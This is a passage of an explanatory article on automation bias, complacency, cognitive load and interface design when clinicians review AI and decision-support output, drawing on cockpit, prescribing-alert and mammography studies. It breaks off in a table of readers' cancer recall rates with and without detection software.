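# How clinicians check AI output: interface design, staged information and automation complacency

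## Why checking AI output is hard, and what staging means

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician patient-specific alerts, predictions or advice. Older systems apply rules that people wrote, such as a warning when a doctor prescribes two drugs that interact. Newer ones use machine learning, which finds associations in large sets of patient data, or large language models (LLMs), which are trained on text and write answers, notes and advice. All of them make mistakes, and hospitals and clinics rely on the clinician who reads the output to catch those mistakes. Psychologists studied how well pilots catch autopilot errors long before hospitals had much automation.

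In an ordinary case, a doctor has four minutes before the next patient, and an AI has drafted a reply to someone who wrote in about a cough. The draft reads well, and below it are buttons to send, edit or discard it. Sending it takes one click, but to check it the doctor would have to open the medication list, find the last chest X-ray report and reread the patient's message, which would use up most of the four minutes.

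The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) describes this as a change in the clinician's role from decision-maker to reviewer. It points out that this arrangement assumes people review AI output effectively and consistently, which they do not always do. *Perceptions of Health Care Professionals on the Integration and Use of AI* (2026), an interview study in cancer care, reports that a few participants had already seen colleagues click and move on without verifying the output. One spoke of "a tendency among some reviewers to just buy the AI's decision". Participants also described clinicians who resist algorithmic support even when it works.

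Time pressure can make a clinician's check meaningless. Janhonen, Saadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Automation complacency*, distinguish decision support from "decision substitution". They argue that if nobody could assess the grounds for a recommendation in the time a clinic allows, the software has in effect made the decision, whatever the vendor calls the product.

### Bias, complacency and the kinds of error

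Automation bias means reaching a particular decision by following an automated suggestion, or the absence of one, instead of searching for and weighing the evidence oneself. A radiologist who reads "no nodule" on the screen and stops searching that image shows automation bias. Automation complacency means checking an automated system less closely over a run of cases than its error rate warrants, usually because it has been reliable. A radiologist who glances at every image for only a few seconds after a month of correct outputs has probably become complacent, even if no error has slipped through yet.

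The two often occur together. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (Challen, Denny and colleagues, 2019) describes clinicians who accept the system's guidance and stop looking for confirming evidence, an effect that is reportedly strongest when the system advises that a case is normal. The paper adds that people are least likely to catch a system's errors when it has generally been reliable, when several tasks compete for their attention and when their shift is ending.

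Two kinds of error follow. A commission error is acting on wrong automated advice, such as prescribing a dose that the software miscalculated. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it, such as overlooking an interaction that produced no warning. They call for different checks. A clinician can question a wrong dose because it is on the screen, but can find a problem the system missed only by looking at the patient or the record independently. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* (Greengrass, 2026), a proposal for how such systems should interact with clinicians, holds that nobody should treat the absence of an alert as evidence that a diagnosis is absent. This is too strong as a claim about probability, since the absence of an alert from a system that catches most cases does make the disease less likely, but as a working rule it guards against clinicians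 relying on that absence alone.

Over-reliance means accepting the AI's output when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting or ignoring it when it is right. A design that corrects one can easily cause the other, so a study that reports only one is incomplete.

### The complacency experiments

The first experimental evidence that complacency affects performance came from the Catholic University of America. In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, a report for the US Navy, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) had 24 adults do three tasks at once in a simulated cockpit. The participants used a joystick to keep a drifting target in the centre of a window, pumped fuel between tanks to hold two levels steady, and watched four gauges whose pointers occasionally moved off centre to signal a malfunction.

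The computer handled the gauges. In every ten-minute block, 16 malfunctions occurred at unpredictable moments. When the computer detected one, a red light came on and the computer fixed the fault within four seconds. When it missed one, the green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press the right key. The experimenters told participants to concentrate on the joystick and the fuel, but also that the automation was not completely reliable and that they had to supervise it and deal with whatever it missed.

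The pattern of reliability varied between participants. For some, the automation caught 14 of the 16 malfunctions (87.5%) in every block, and for others it caught 9 of 16 (56.25%) in every block. For the rest, it alternated between those two levels every ten minutes. The researchers expected steady automation to make people complacent, drawing on the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea that people who see a device behave the same way each time form a view of it early and stop revising it.

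The groups did not differ reliably in the first block, but in all eleven later blocks, as expected, the group whose automation varied in reliability caught more of its failures. Their detection rate passed 80% after the fourth block, while the rate for the constant-reliability group stayed low. For the last 20 minutes, the experimenters switched the automation off to imitate a total breakdown. The constant-reliability group then improved, but never reached the other group's level.

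Both groups had detected malfunctions equally well when they did the job by hand, so a difference in skill doesn't explain the gap. The better group also did not respond more slowly or neglect the joystick or the fuel to watch the gauges. Among people with constant automation, those whose system missed seven malfunctions in every block were not detectably better at monitoring it than those whose system missed two. This surprising result suggests that a steady pattern made people complacent even when the system was plainly bad. But with 24 people spread over four arrangements, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

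*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), the journal article that followed, reports two experiments with 40 people in total. The clear gap appeared after about 20 minutes under automation. The comparison that matters most for hospitals is between doing three tasks and doing one. The complacency seen with three tasks did not appear when watching the gauges was the participants' only task. They then caught the failures very efficiently, and varying the automation's reliability made no difference.

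These were laboratory volunteers watching pointers, and clinical work differs in some ways that probably make the clinician's job harder. A participant who caught a failure saw the pointer return to centre at once, whereas a doctor who accepts a wrong risk score may never find out. Clinical AI may also err far less often than once in eight, which would give clinicians fewer chances to learn to distrust it. The 1992 report suggests that complacency could still limit performance after a breakdown if the automation had been at least 99% reliable, but it did not test this.

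### Attention, and why telling people to check has helped little

Seventeen years later, Raja Parasuraman, who led the complacency experiments, and the psychologist Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research on complacency and automation bias in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). Researchers had mostly treated the two as separate subjects, but Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that both depend on attention. A person with several tasks has to divide limited attention among them. Manual tasks visibly need it right away, as when a target drifts or a patient is waiting. An automated task that has been going well demands very little, so the person's attention moves away from it. In complacency, the person checks the raw information less often than they should. In automation bias, the person may look at that information but rely on the system's suggestion instead of working through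 it.

On this account, carelessness has little to do with character. Moving attention away from a reliable system is sensible most of the time, and people are rewarded for it in nearly every case, because the output was right and they used the time for something else. Janhonen and colleagues call complacency partly "learned carelessness" and conclude that experts are no better protected from it than amateurs.

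Parasuraman and Manzey reach the same view from the experiments. They found complacency in both novices and experts, and simple practice did not overcome it. Automation bias also appeared in both groups, in teams as well as individuals, and neither training nor instructions prevented it. In the 1992 experiment, every participant was instructed to supervise, and the constant-reliability group still missed failures. Because everyone received the instruction, the experiment cannot show whether it helped a little. One reason, on the attention account, is that an instruction to verify changes what people intend to do but does not remove competing tasks or add time to the appointment. A clinician who has seen a hundred correct outputs also has experience suggesting that checking is unnecessary.

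Some measures may still work. In Parasuraman and Manzey's model, complacency and bias arise from the person, the situation and the automation together, and a hospital can change the last two. Janhonen and colleagues suggest making users more accountable, improving working conditions and lowering cognitive demand. The review also predates software that writes fluent prose. Many people suspect that confident, well-formed sentences make automation bias worse. *Augmentation or erosion* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes the idea as plausible but found no study that had tested it directly.

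### Cognitive load and how researchers measure it

If attention is the scarce resource, the next thing to ask is what uses it up. Cognitive load is the demand that a task and its display place on working memory and attention. Part of it comes from the task and psychologists call it intrinsic load: a patient with four interacting diseases is harder to think about than a patient with one. The rest, extraneous load, comes from how the information reaches the person, for instance from duplicated entries, a cluttered screen or a result three clicks away. (Older accounts add a third kind, for the effort of learning, which later ones fold into the first.)

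The split matters for design because a better screen can remove extraneous load without harming the patient, while intrinsic load is the clinical work itself. Greengrass warns against software that minimises both. Deciding what to read first and which finding deserves attention feels like a burden, but it is also a skill that clinicians may lose if they never exercise it. More immediately, software that spares clinicians the effort of thinking through a case may also remove the process by which they would have noticed an error.

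Researchers measure cognitive load with questionnaires, task performance and physiological signals. *The impact of intraoperative optical coherence tomography on cognitive load* (2025), a study of simulated eye surgery, used a questionnaire, the time and precision of the surgeon's movements, and recordings from the eyes and heart.

The standard questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, which Sandra Hart of NASA's Ames Research Center developed in the 1980s. NASA lists its six scales as mental demand, physical demand, temporal demand (time pressure), performance, effort and frustration. In the traditional version, a person rates each from 0 to 100, then compares the scales in pairs, picking the more important each time. These choices determine each scale's weight in the final average. *The Impact of Electronic Health Records on Family Physicians* (2026) explains that this procedure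 takes time and has fallen out of favour, and that many researchers now take the plain average of the six ratings. Comparing scores from different studies therefore requires some care, particularly since some researchers use only three or four of the scales.

A questionnaire is filled in after the task and depends on self-judgement. Timing is objective, but a slow reader may be struggling or may be checking thoroughly. According to *Comparing Eye-Tracking Metrics with the Driver Activity Load Index* (2026), the main attraction of eye tracking is that it can follow a person during the task without interrupting it. But its signals can also be ambiguous. The paper cites an experiment with the video game Pong in which players' pupils widened most at moderate difficulty and less when the game was easy or very hard, so a narrow pupil could mean either.

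Ekin, Krejtz and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction of intrinsic and extraneous cognitive load with oculometric and biometric indicators*, tested whether eye, heart and skin measurements can distinguish the two kinds of load. Thirty-three students did easy and hard mental arithmetic to create intrinsic load. For extraneous load, they searched for a vertical striped patch among ten patches, which was easy when the others were all horizontal and hard when they pointed in random directions. A statistical model that combined the measurements could separate the two kinds of load, and low load from high. How long the eyes rested on a point and how far they jumped contributed most. However, each kind of load came with its own task, so the model may have learned to tell arithmetic from visual search, and a clinical screen involves reasoning and searching at the same time.

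In hospitals, AI's effect on workload depends on the type of software. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* (Gong, Bang and Lee, 2026) reviewed 21 studies with 2,885 professionals. Tools that draft notes from a recorded consultation generally lowered reported workload, though mostly among people who had volunteered to try them early. AI for reading images and supporting decisions had mixed results. An alert system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, raised the average NASA-TLX workload score of children's emergency staff from 43 to 57. A guidance tool for paediatricians roughly halved their ratings of mental demand in a simulation. An AI that marked suspicious areas on prostate scans did not significantly change radiologists' scores, but their reading time rose from 15.7 to 23.1 minutes.

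Gong and colleagues use the term "verification burden" for the effort of checking AI output against one's own judgement. They note that none of the 21 studies measured this burden, automation bias or complacency with a validated instrument. A low score on a load questionnaire could mean that the software presents its output clearly or that the clinician has stopped checking it. To distinguish between the two, studies also need to count the errors that clinicians catch and miss.

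### What information staging covers

Greengrass observes that the same recommendation can help a clinician deliberate, be ignored, or end the search for a diagnosis too soon, depending on when it appears, how the system frames it and what else the clinician is dealing with. Information staging means deciding when, in what order and in how much detail AI output appears, and whether it interrupts the clinician. A hospital can often change these aspects of the screen and workflow without changing the AI model.

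Timing is when the output arrives in the course of the work. A warning that arrives before the doctor has examined the patient can speed up treatment, but it can also lead the doctor to settle on a diagnosis before considering the alternatives. A warning that arrives after the doctor has signed the orders doesn't influence the doctor's initial reasoning, but acting on it means undoing work.

The order in which the clinician sees or does things is separate from the timing. Seeing the AI's answer before forming their own may lead to anchoring, where the first answer a person sees influences their later judgement. A cognitive forcing design makes the clinician think first, for example by having them record an answer before the AI's appears. This takes extra time on every case, including the large majority in which the AI is right.

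A system can display one word ("high"), a probability, the findings behind its output, or the full record those findings came from. A single word gives a reviewer almost nothing to check. A page of reasons gives plenty, but only if the reviewer reads it, and Greengrass points out that a generated explanation is itself an output that may be wrong. One compromise is progressive disclosure, which shows a short summary first and the supporting detail on request. The least detailed option is selective prediction, in which the AI withholds outputs likely to be wrong and displays a message that it is deferring to the human.

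An interruptive alert blocks the screen until the clinician responds. A quiet alert lets them keep working, but it sits in a margin where a busy person may never look. Blocking the screen ensures that the message is displayed, but not that anyone thinks about it, and frequent useless interruptions lead to alert fatigue, in which clinicians pay less attention to alerts in general.

An invented example shows how the four choices combine. Two hospitals buy the same sepsis model and would score the same on a test of its accuracy, but they display its output differently. In one, a red box reading "HIGH SEPSIS RISK" covers the record as soon as the doctor opens it, and the doctor must click to continue. In the other, the doctor first enters a working diagnosis, and then a line appears beside it with the estimated risk and the three measurements that raised it most. The red box would probably cause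 more commission errors among doctors who trust it and more reflexive dismissals among doctors who have seen too many. The second design should better protect the doctor's own judgement, but it delays the warning for patients who need treatment within the hour, and a doctor in a hurry may skip the line.

### Measuring reliance, with a worked example

Two rates measure how well a clinician checks AI output. The over-reliance rate is the share of wrong outputs the clinician accepts, and the under-reliance rate is the share of correct outputs the clinician rejects. An overall figure such as "clinicians agreed with the AI 90% of the time" shows neither rate, because it combines agreement with correct outputs and agreement with wrong ones.

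Some studies report accuracy separately for right and wrong advice. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (2026), clinicians reached the correct diagnosis 62.5% of the time when the support system suggested the right one and 40.0% of the time when it suggested a wrong one. The gap is consistent with automation bias, as the paper says, but measuring how much harm the wrong advice did would also require the clinicians' unaided accuracy on the same cases, because cases that mislead an AI may be hard for people too. The study also found that clinicians' confidence did not vary with whether the system was right, which is a problem for any safeguard that relies on people checking when they feel unsure.

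The combined effect of the two rates is easy to underestimate. In an invented example, an AI produces 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are wrong. Every reviewer below wrongly overturns 2% of the 950 right outputs, which creates 19 new errors. The reviewers differ only in how many of the wrong outputs they catch, and the example assumes they correct every error they catch.

| Who decides | Wrong outputs caught | Wrong outputs left | New errors from overturning right outputs | Errors in total |
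|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | none | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Reviewer who catches 60% | 30 | 20 | 19 | 39 |
| Reviewer who catches 38% | 19 | 31 | 19 | 50 |
| Reviewer who catches 30% | 15 | 35 | 19 | 54 |

Review improves on the AI alone only when the reviewer corrects more wrong outputs than they overturn right ones. The reviewer who catches 60% of the wrong outputs has an over-reliance rate of 40%. They correct 30 errors but overturn 19 right outputs, for a net gain of 11. The reviewer who catches 30% corrects 15 real errors but still leaves the results worse than if no one had reviewed them, and would have no way of noticing.

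This condition becomes harder to meet as the AI improves. If only 10 of the 1,000 outputs are wrong, a reviewer who overturns 2% of the other 990 adds about 20 errors. Even if they catch all 10 original errors, they end up with twice as many errors as the AI alone. The reviewer would have to correct far less often while still finding the roughly one output in a hundred that is wrong. The participants with steady automation did badly at this kind of monitoring.

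Counting all errors equally is a simplification, because missing a cancer is far worse than ordering an unnecessary scan. A reviewer who overturns many "normal" results may reduce overall harm even while making more errors in total. A hospital could weight each error by its harm and use the same arithmetic, but it would still need to know which outputs were wrong. In ordinary practice, it often learns this months later or never, so many researchers plant known errors and count how many reviewers find them.

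## Prescribing alerts: interruption, workload and missed errors

Prescribing alerts are among the most common forms of clinical decision support, and many interrupt the doctor's work. In a rule-based system, people list the drug pairs that interact, the highest safe doses and the conditions that make a drug unsafe. When a doctor enters an order, the software checks it against those lists and the patient's recorded drugs, allergies and illnesses. If it finds a problem, a box opens, and the doctor must remove the drug or override the alert, often with a typed reason, before continuing.

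The number of drug pairs to check grows quickly, from three for a patient on three drugs to 28 for a patient on eight. Brand names can also hide what a tablet contains. *Reducing Prescription Errors Through Information Intervention* (Shao, Choudhary and Majumdar, 2026) gives the example of Dytor Plus and Telsar, which interact because Dytor Plus contains spironolactone and Telsar contains telmisartan. Nobody can remember every such pair, so people do this check badly and software is useful for it. But a simple rule that flags the pair doesn't account for whether the patient has taken both drugs safely for years, or whether the doctor has already arranged the blood test that makes the combination acceptable.

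Some alerts have little to do with safety. In *Physicians' Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* (2025), a survey at one hospital, the most disliked alert was a notice that pharmacists would not check prescriptions after a certain time. The second most disliked was a warning that the hospital would be paid less for a prescription with too many drugs.

### What override rates measure

Doctors override most prescribing alerts. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2020), a review of 23 studies, reports override rates from 46.2% to 96.2%. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) gives the newest pooled figure, an override rate of 79.8% for drug-drug interaction alerts (95% confidence interval 73.0% to 86.7%). Individual studies ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%.

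Such figures are weak evidence of alert fatigue, though people often cite them as proof. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one that said how to tell whether alert fatigue was present. They argue that fatigued doctors would override every kind of alert at a similar rate. In one study they discuss, the rates differed by type, and interaction alerts had the most inappropriate overrides but not the most overrides overall. This could mean that doctors underrate interactions, or that interactions are badly explained in the alerts. Ray and colleagues propose measuring fatigue as a lasting fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline.

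Many overrides are also correct. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* covers 24,849 interaction alerts in US primary care between 2009 and 2011, of which doctors accepted 40%. The researchers reviewed eight overrides from each of the 62 prescribers who overrode most often, and judged 68.2% of the 496 appropriate. The other 158 put patients at risk of harms such as a sharp fall in blood pressure or damage to the heart. Across the studies in the 2020 review, the proportion of overrides judged appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100%.

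Doctors can also override an alert after careful thought. One hospital made them telephone a pharmacist for a password before overriding an alert about a contraindicated drug pair, and they still overrode 65.3% of these alerts, according to *Physicians' responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides*. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* points out that doctors may click past an alert and then order a heart tracing because of it. The log then records the alert as ignored even though it changed the patient's care. It is harder to establish whether patients end up better off, and only five of the 44 studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed assessed clinical outcomes.

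### The simulated prescribing experiment

Override rates cover only alerts that appeared, so they cannot show how doctors behave when the software fails to flag a dangerous order. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) tested both situations with 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degree.

Each student worked through nine written cases on a simulated prescribing system. Each case gave a short patient history and a list of medicines to prescribe, one of which was dangerous for that patient. A pharmacist rated one of the nine planted errors potentially lethal, five serious and three significant. In three cases, the software correctly raised an alert only for the dangerous medicine. In another three, it raised no alert for the dangerous medicine and a false alert for a safe one. In the remaining three, the students knew they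 had no decision support. Students could always use a standard drug reference within the system, which contained the information needed to find the error and check any alert.

Here an omission error meant prescribing the dangerous medicine, and a commission error meant leaving out the safe one.

| Decision support | Omission errors | Commission errors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 7.4% |
| Correct | 8.3% | 5.3% |
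| Incorrect | 77.8% | 64.3% |

Correct alerts helped a great deal, since students working alone missed about half of the dangerous medicines. But when the software missed the danger, students did much worse than with no software. This 28.7-point difference is the clearest sign of automation bias in the experiment, because no alert appeared for the dangerous drug in either condition, and the only difference was whether students believed software was checking for them.

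The researchers had told everyone that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and to always double-check them against the reference. As in the 1992 cockpit experiment, the instruction did not prevent the errors. But the software was wrong in half of the assisted cases, far more often than the students had been led to expect, and they learned this only afterwards. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how often errors occur on a ward. Experienced prescribers, who know more of the dangerous combinations, might also do better.

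Lyell and colleagues found no effect of interruptions or harder cases on automation bias, though they had expected both to make it worse. The interruption was a dose calculation that appeared while the student was reading drug information. The partly completed orders stayed on the screen, which probably made the task easy to resume. The harder cases listed eight medicines instead of three, with seventeen pieces of information instead of six. But students without support missed nearly half of the errors even in the easy cases, so the two levels may have been too close in difficulty to reveal an effect.

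### Checking without seeing, and the effect of time pressure

The system had also recorded which drug references the students opened and for how long. Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera (2019), in *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*, analysed these records, excluding the interrupted cases. Among students who opened at least one reference, those without decision support spent 34% of their time reading references, compared with 18.2% with correct support and 26.6% with incorrect support. When the software missed the dangerous medicine, fewer students looked that medicine up than when they had no software.

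Many students made errors even after opening the right reference page. With incorrect support, 46% missed the dangerous medicine despite having opened the reference that described the problem, compared with 35% without support. For false alerts, 45.9% left out the safe medicine even after opening the page that contradicted the alert. Psychologists call this "looking but not seeing". Students who avoided errors spent somewhat more of their time in the references (28.4% against 24.7% for omission errors), so brief or inattentive reading may partly explain the failures. But the researchers did not assign reading times, and more careful students may have both read longer and made fewer mistakes. A hospital that treats clicks on "view evidence" as proof of verification would record many of these failures as checks.

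In the harder cases, the share of time spent on references fell from 33.6% to 19.5%, yet students opened the relevant page about as often and made no more automation bias errors. In a 2018 analysis, the same three researchers reported that students found the harder cases more demanding, but that those who made omission errors reported lower cognitive load than the others. Commission errors showed no such difference. The result fits the earlier point that a low workload score may come from someone who has stopped checking. It also makes overload an unlikely explanation for the missed errors in this experiment, and suggests that students relied on the software to save effort they were capable of making.

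None of these students had a time limit. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues imposed one on 28 pathology experts, most with over 15 years' experience. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, half of the images had a ten-second countdown. The AI was a working model, highly accurate on about half of the images and substantially wrong on the rest. The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum for one kind of DNA test.

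In 38 of 560 assisted judgements (7%), an expert who had been correct alone moved to the wrong side after seeing a wrong AI estimate. This happened equally often with and without time pressure, in 19 of 280 judgements each. In those cases, the experts' estimates missed the true value by an average of 27.8 percentage points under time pressure and 19.4 without it. Chance could easily produce that gap, because each group had only 19 cases and the errors varied widely. Better evidence comes from the full set of images, where the experts moved further towards the AI's estimate under time pressure. On a scale from 0 (ignoring it) to 1 (adopting it), the average rose from 0.48 to 0.54.

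The denominator of the 7% includes all the images on which the AI was right, so the figure is not an over-reliance rate. Some of the 38 changes may also be ordinary inconsistency, since a second estimate near 25% can fall on either side of it and the experts never repeated the task without AI. In another 29 cases the AI moved an expert from wrong to right, so by this measure it made more judgements wrong than it corrected, although it brought the estimates closer to the truth on average. Together with the prescribing study, the results suggest that automation bias does not depend on time pressure, but that hurried people may follow a wrong suggestion further.

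### Choosing a threshold

Designers of an alert system must decide how suspicious an order has to be to trigger an alert. Suppose doctors write 1,000 orders, of which 10 are dangerous. Sensitivity is the share of the 10 dangerous orders that trigger an alert, and the false-alarm rate is the share of the 990 safe orders that do.

| Setting | True alerts | False alerts | All alerts | Dangerous orders with no alert |
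|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% sensitivity, 10% false alarms | 9 | 99 | 108 | 1 |
| 70% sensitivity, 1% false alarms | 7 | about 10 | about 17 | 3 |

At the sensitive setting, one alert in twelve is correct. At the stricter setting, about two in five are correct, but two additional dangerous orders pass without a warning. Real systems can perform much like the sensitive setting. An article from Pharmaceutical Press cites an emergency department where only 28 of 382 alerts (7.3%) were clinically appropriate.

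The better setting for patients depends on the share of true alerts that doctors act on. If they act on 90% at both settings, the sensitive one stops about eight dangerous orders and the stricter one about six. But if the sensitive setting's eleven false alarms for every true one tire doctors until they act on only 40% of its true alerts, it stops fewer than four. The stricter setting stops more dangerous orders whenever doctors act on its true alerts at more than 9/7 (about 1.3) times the rate they would under the sensitive one.

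If doctors behaved like the students, they would miss 78% of the dangerous orders that trigger no alert, compared with 49% if they had no software. They would then miss about 0.8 errors at the sensitive setting, which leaves one such order without an alert, and about 2.3 at the stricter setting, which leaves three. If they also acted on 90% of true alerts, the total would be 1.7 dangerous prescriptions at the sensitive setting and 3.0 at the stricter one.

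False alerts can also harm patients. If doctors withheld safe medicines after false alerts as often as the students did (64.3%), about 64 patients would go without a medicine they could safely take at the sensitive setting, and about six at the stricter one. Practising doctors override most alerts, which protects many of those patients but endangers others when the alert is true.

### Tiered and quiet alerts

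A single threshold treats a lethal combination and a mild one alike. Tiered alerts separate them by severity. The most severe interactions block the order, intermediate ones open a box that the doctor can override, and mild ones appear as a line of text or not at all. (AI Consult, an LLM tool used in Kenyan clinics, also has three levels of alert.)

The best-known evidence that tiering raises compliance is a 2009 comparison by Paterno and colleagues of two US academic hospitals whose software drew on the same interaction-checking service. Doctors complied with 29% of alerts at the hospital with tiers and 10% at the one without. For the most severe alerts, compliance was 34% at the hospital without tiers and 100% at the tiered hospital, where the software did not let doctors override them. Moderate alerts are a better comparison because doctors could override them at both hospitals, and compliance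 was again 29% against 10%. The two hospitals may have differed in other ways that affected compliance, but a threefold difference would still be more than enough to justify the stricter setting in the example above if it held for true alerts.

The American Medical Informatics Association's *Best Practices for Reducing Unnecessary Medication Alerts* (2025) advises hospitals to limit interaction alerts to severe risks. But a "severe" label does not guarantee attention. The 2022 hospital evaluation that described delayed responses to alerts also cites a study in which doctors overrode 87.3% of alerts in the highest category. More than half concerned ondansetron, a common anti-nausea drug, given with other drugs that can disturb the heart's rhythm. If doctors see a top-tier warning every day and nearly always reject it, they may start to reject other warnings in that tier too.

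Severe warnings can also appear without interrupting the doctor. Shao and colleagues ran a randomised field experiment with about 1,700 doctors on HealthPlix, a large Indian medical records platform that employs one of the three researchers. For one group, the prescribing screen highlighted major drug interactions as the doctor wrote but required no response, while the other group saw no highlights. Over 2.81 million prescriptions, doctors with the highlights made 8.6% fewer interaction errors. At first they mostly removed flagged drugs, but over time they also wrote fewer dangerous pairs to begin with, including pairs the software had never flagged for them. They saw as many patients as before and took no longer to write prescriptions.

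The reduction was modest, and most of the errors remained. Because the control group saw no warnings, the experiment cannot show whether a warning that blocked the screen would have prevented more. It does show that doctors can learn from a warning they are free to ignore, which is evidence against the idea that only interruption changes behaviour. A hospital would still have good reason to block an order for a drug combination that is likely to kill.

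### Machine-learned filtering

Thresholds and tiers control how a system uses a given set of warnings. Machine learning might improve the warnings themselves by using patient details and past prescribing to separate dangerous orders from unusual but safe ones. If it works, it can cut false alarms without missing more errors.

In *Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2025) followed 44 doctors at a Taiwanese hospital for a year. Their system, MedGuard, had learned from 1.3 billion prescriptions which drugs normally go with which diagnoses. When a drug matched nothing in the patient's record, the system raised an alert and suggested a diagnosis that would explain it. Only 2.28% of 438,558 prescriptions triggered an alert, and doctors accepted a suggestion in 56.55% of those cases. Acceptance fell from 72% to 51% during the year and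 then levelled off. The decline could be due to early alert fatigue, or to the additional doctors and departments that joined over the same months. Acceptance also varied by department, from 96.59% in ophthalmology to zero in rheumatology.

The acceptance rate is higher than the usual 20% or so, but the two aren't directly comparable because a doctor could accept an alert by adding the suggested diagnosis to the record. This often corrects the paperwork and leaves the drug unchanged. Adding a diagnosis could also be the quickest way to clear the alert. The study had no comparison group, and some of its researchers work for the company that makes MedGuard.

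*Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm* (2026) reports larger effects from MedAware, a machine-learned system used at Sheba Medical Center in Israel. MedAware produced close to 100 times fewer alerts than the hospital's old rules, and its alerts were five times more clinically relevant and led to over eight times as many prescribing changes. If that last figure is a rate per alert, as seems likely, the total number of changes fell to about a twelfth. The ratios alone don't show whether the lost changes were unnecessary or would have prevented harm. At two Boston hospitals, the existing software would not have raised 68.2% of MedAware's alerts, so this approach can also find errors that the rules miss.

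Filters that learn from doctors' own responses may also perpetuate poor decisions, as *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) warns. If doctors wrongly override about a third of the time, as the most frequent overriders did in the US primary care sample, a filter trained on their responses will learn to hide some of the alerts they most needed. The doctors would then see no warning, as in the condition where the students missed most errors. The same paper notes that filters trained at one organisation may not work at another. A scoping review summarised in AHRQ PSNet's *The use of artificial intelligence to optimize medication alerts* (2024) found that AI reduced inappropriate alerts in the included studies, but none of them reported testing the model on external data.

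Machine learning can also suggest changes to the rules behind alerts and leave people to decide which alerts to suppress. Researchers at Vanderbilt University Medical Center trained a model to do this, and the center's *AI aids efforts to cut nuisance alerts for health care teams* (2024) reports that the model's suggestions matched changes clinicians had made by hand. The model also identified alerts that staff dismissed because of problems with workflow, training or staffing, which changing the threshold would not fix.

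## Breast screening: when radiologists see the AI's opinion

Prescribing alerts respond to an order the doctor has already written. In breast screening, radiologists can see an AI's opinion before, during or after their own reading, so some of the best evidence on timing comes from this field.

A screening mammogram usually consists of four X-ray images, two views of each breast. In Germany, two radiologists read them independently. If either sees something suspicious, both discuss the images with a head radiologist, and if the suspicion remains, the programme recalls the woman for further tests. In the PRAIM study, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, 2025) followed about 460,000 women through this process. Of every 1,000 women, radiologists recalled 42, took biopsies from 10 and diagnosed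 cancer in 6.

AI can mark suspicious areas on the images, or show a score or category beside them, while the radiologist reads. It can sort the worklist before anyone opens an image, so that some women get two readers and others get one. It can also show nothing until the radiologist has called the images normal, and then display a warning if its result differs. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the ScreenTrustCAD study, in which the AI acted as a separate reader and the radiologists did not see its results during their readings.

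### Why people miss rare cancers

Nearly every mammogram a screening radiologist reads is normal, and people are more likely to miss things that are rare. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, describes a 2005 experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched images for a target. They missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did and 30% when one in a hundred did. People seem to stop searching sooner when they expect to find nothing, and to want more evidence before they report a target. Evans and colleagues later inserted a mammogram with a known cancer into trained readers' clinical work, and the readers missed it 30% of the time.

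Making cancer common has the opposite effect. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, collected 758 old Swedish mammograms, half from women diagnosed with cancer within two years. Radiologists who reread them caught 81% of the cancers (their sensitivity), versus 61% in the original screening. But they correctly cleared only 67% of the healthy women (their specificity), versus 98% originally. Nobody had told them how many women had cancer, and the researchers think they gradually sensed it and became more willing to recall women. The new readers also had no earlier images for comparison, and their false alarms had no consequences for patients.

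Many experiments on AI in mammography use image sets in which at least half of the women have cancer, so their error rates do not carry over directly to screening. An AI that sorts the worklist also changes how common cancer is among the images a radiologist opens, and so probably changes how the radiologist reads them.

### Computer-aided detection and the cancers it left unmarked

The computer-aided detection programs of the 1990s to 2010s marked areas of a mammogram that might contain cancer. One, R2 ImageChecker, marked around 90% of cancers but placed about two marks per case, and in ordinary screening nearly all of these were false alarms. In a British trial with 50 readers and 180 cases, its marks made no significant difference to sensitivity or specificity.

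In *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) studied how readers behaved when the software missed a cancer. Such misses had been too rare in the earlier trial to measure their effect. The researchers assembled 60 cases, 30 with cancer, and deliberately included 20 cancers that the software had missed, leaving nine unmarked and marking only the wrong places on the other eleven. Twenty readers from the earlier trial judged the cases using the films and a paper printout of the software's marks, with instructions to look at the films first. Their sensitivity was so low that the researchers asked 19 other readers to judge the same cases without the software.

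| Cancers | Recalled by readers with the software | Recalled by readers without it |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly marked (10) | 81% | 90% |
| Marked only in the wrong place (11) | 53% | 66% |
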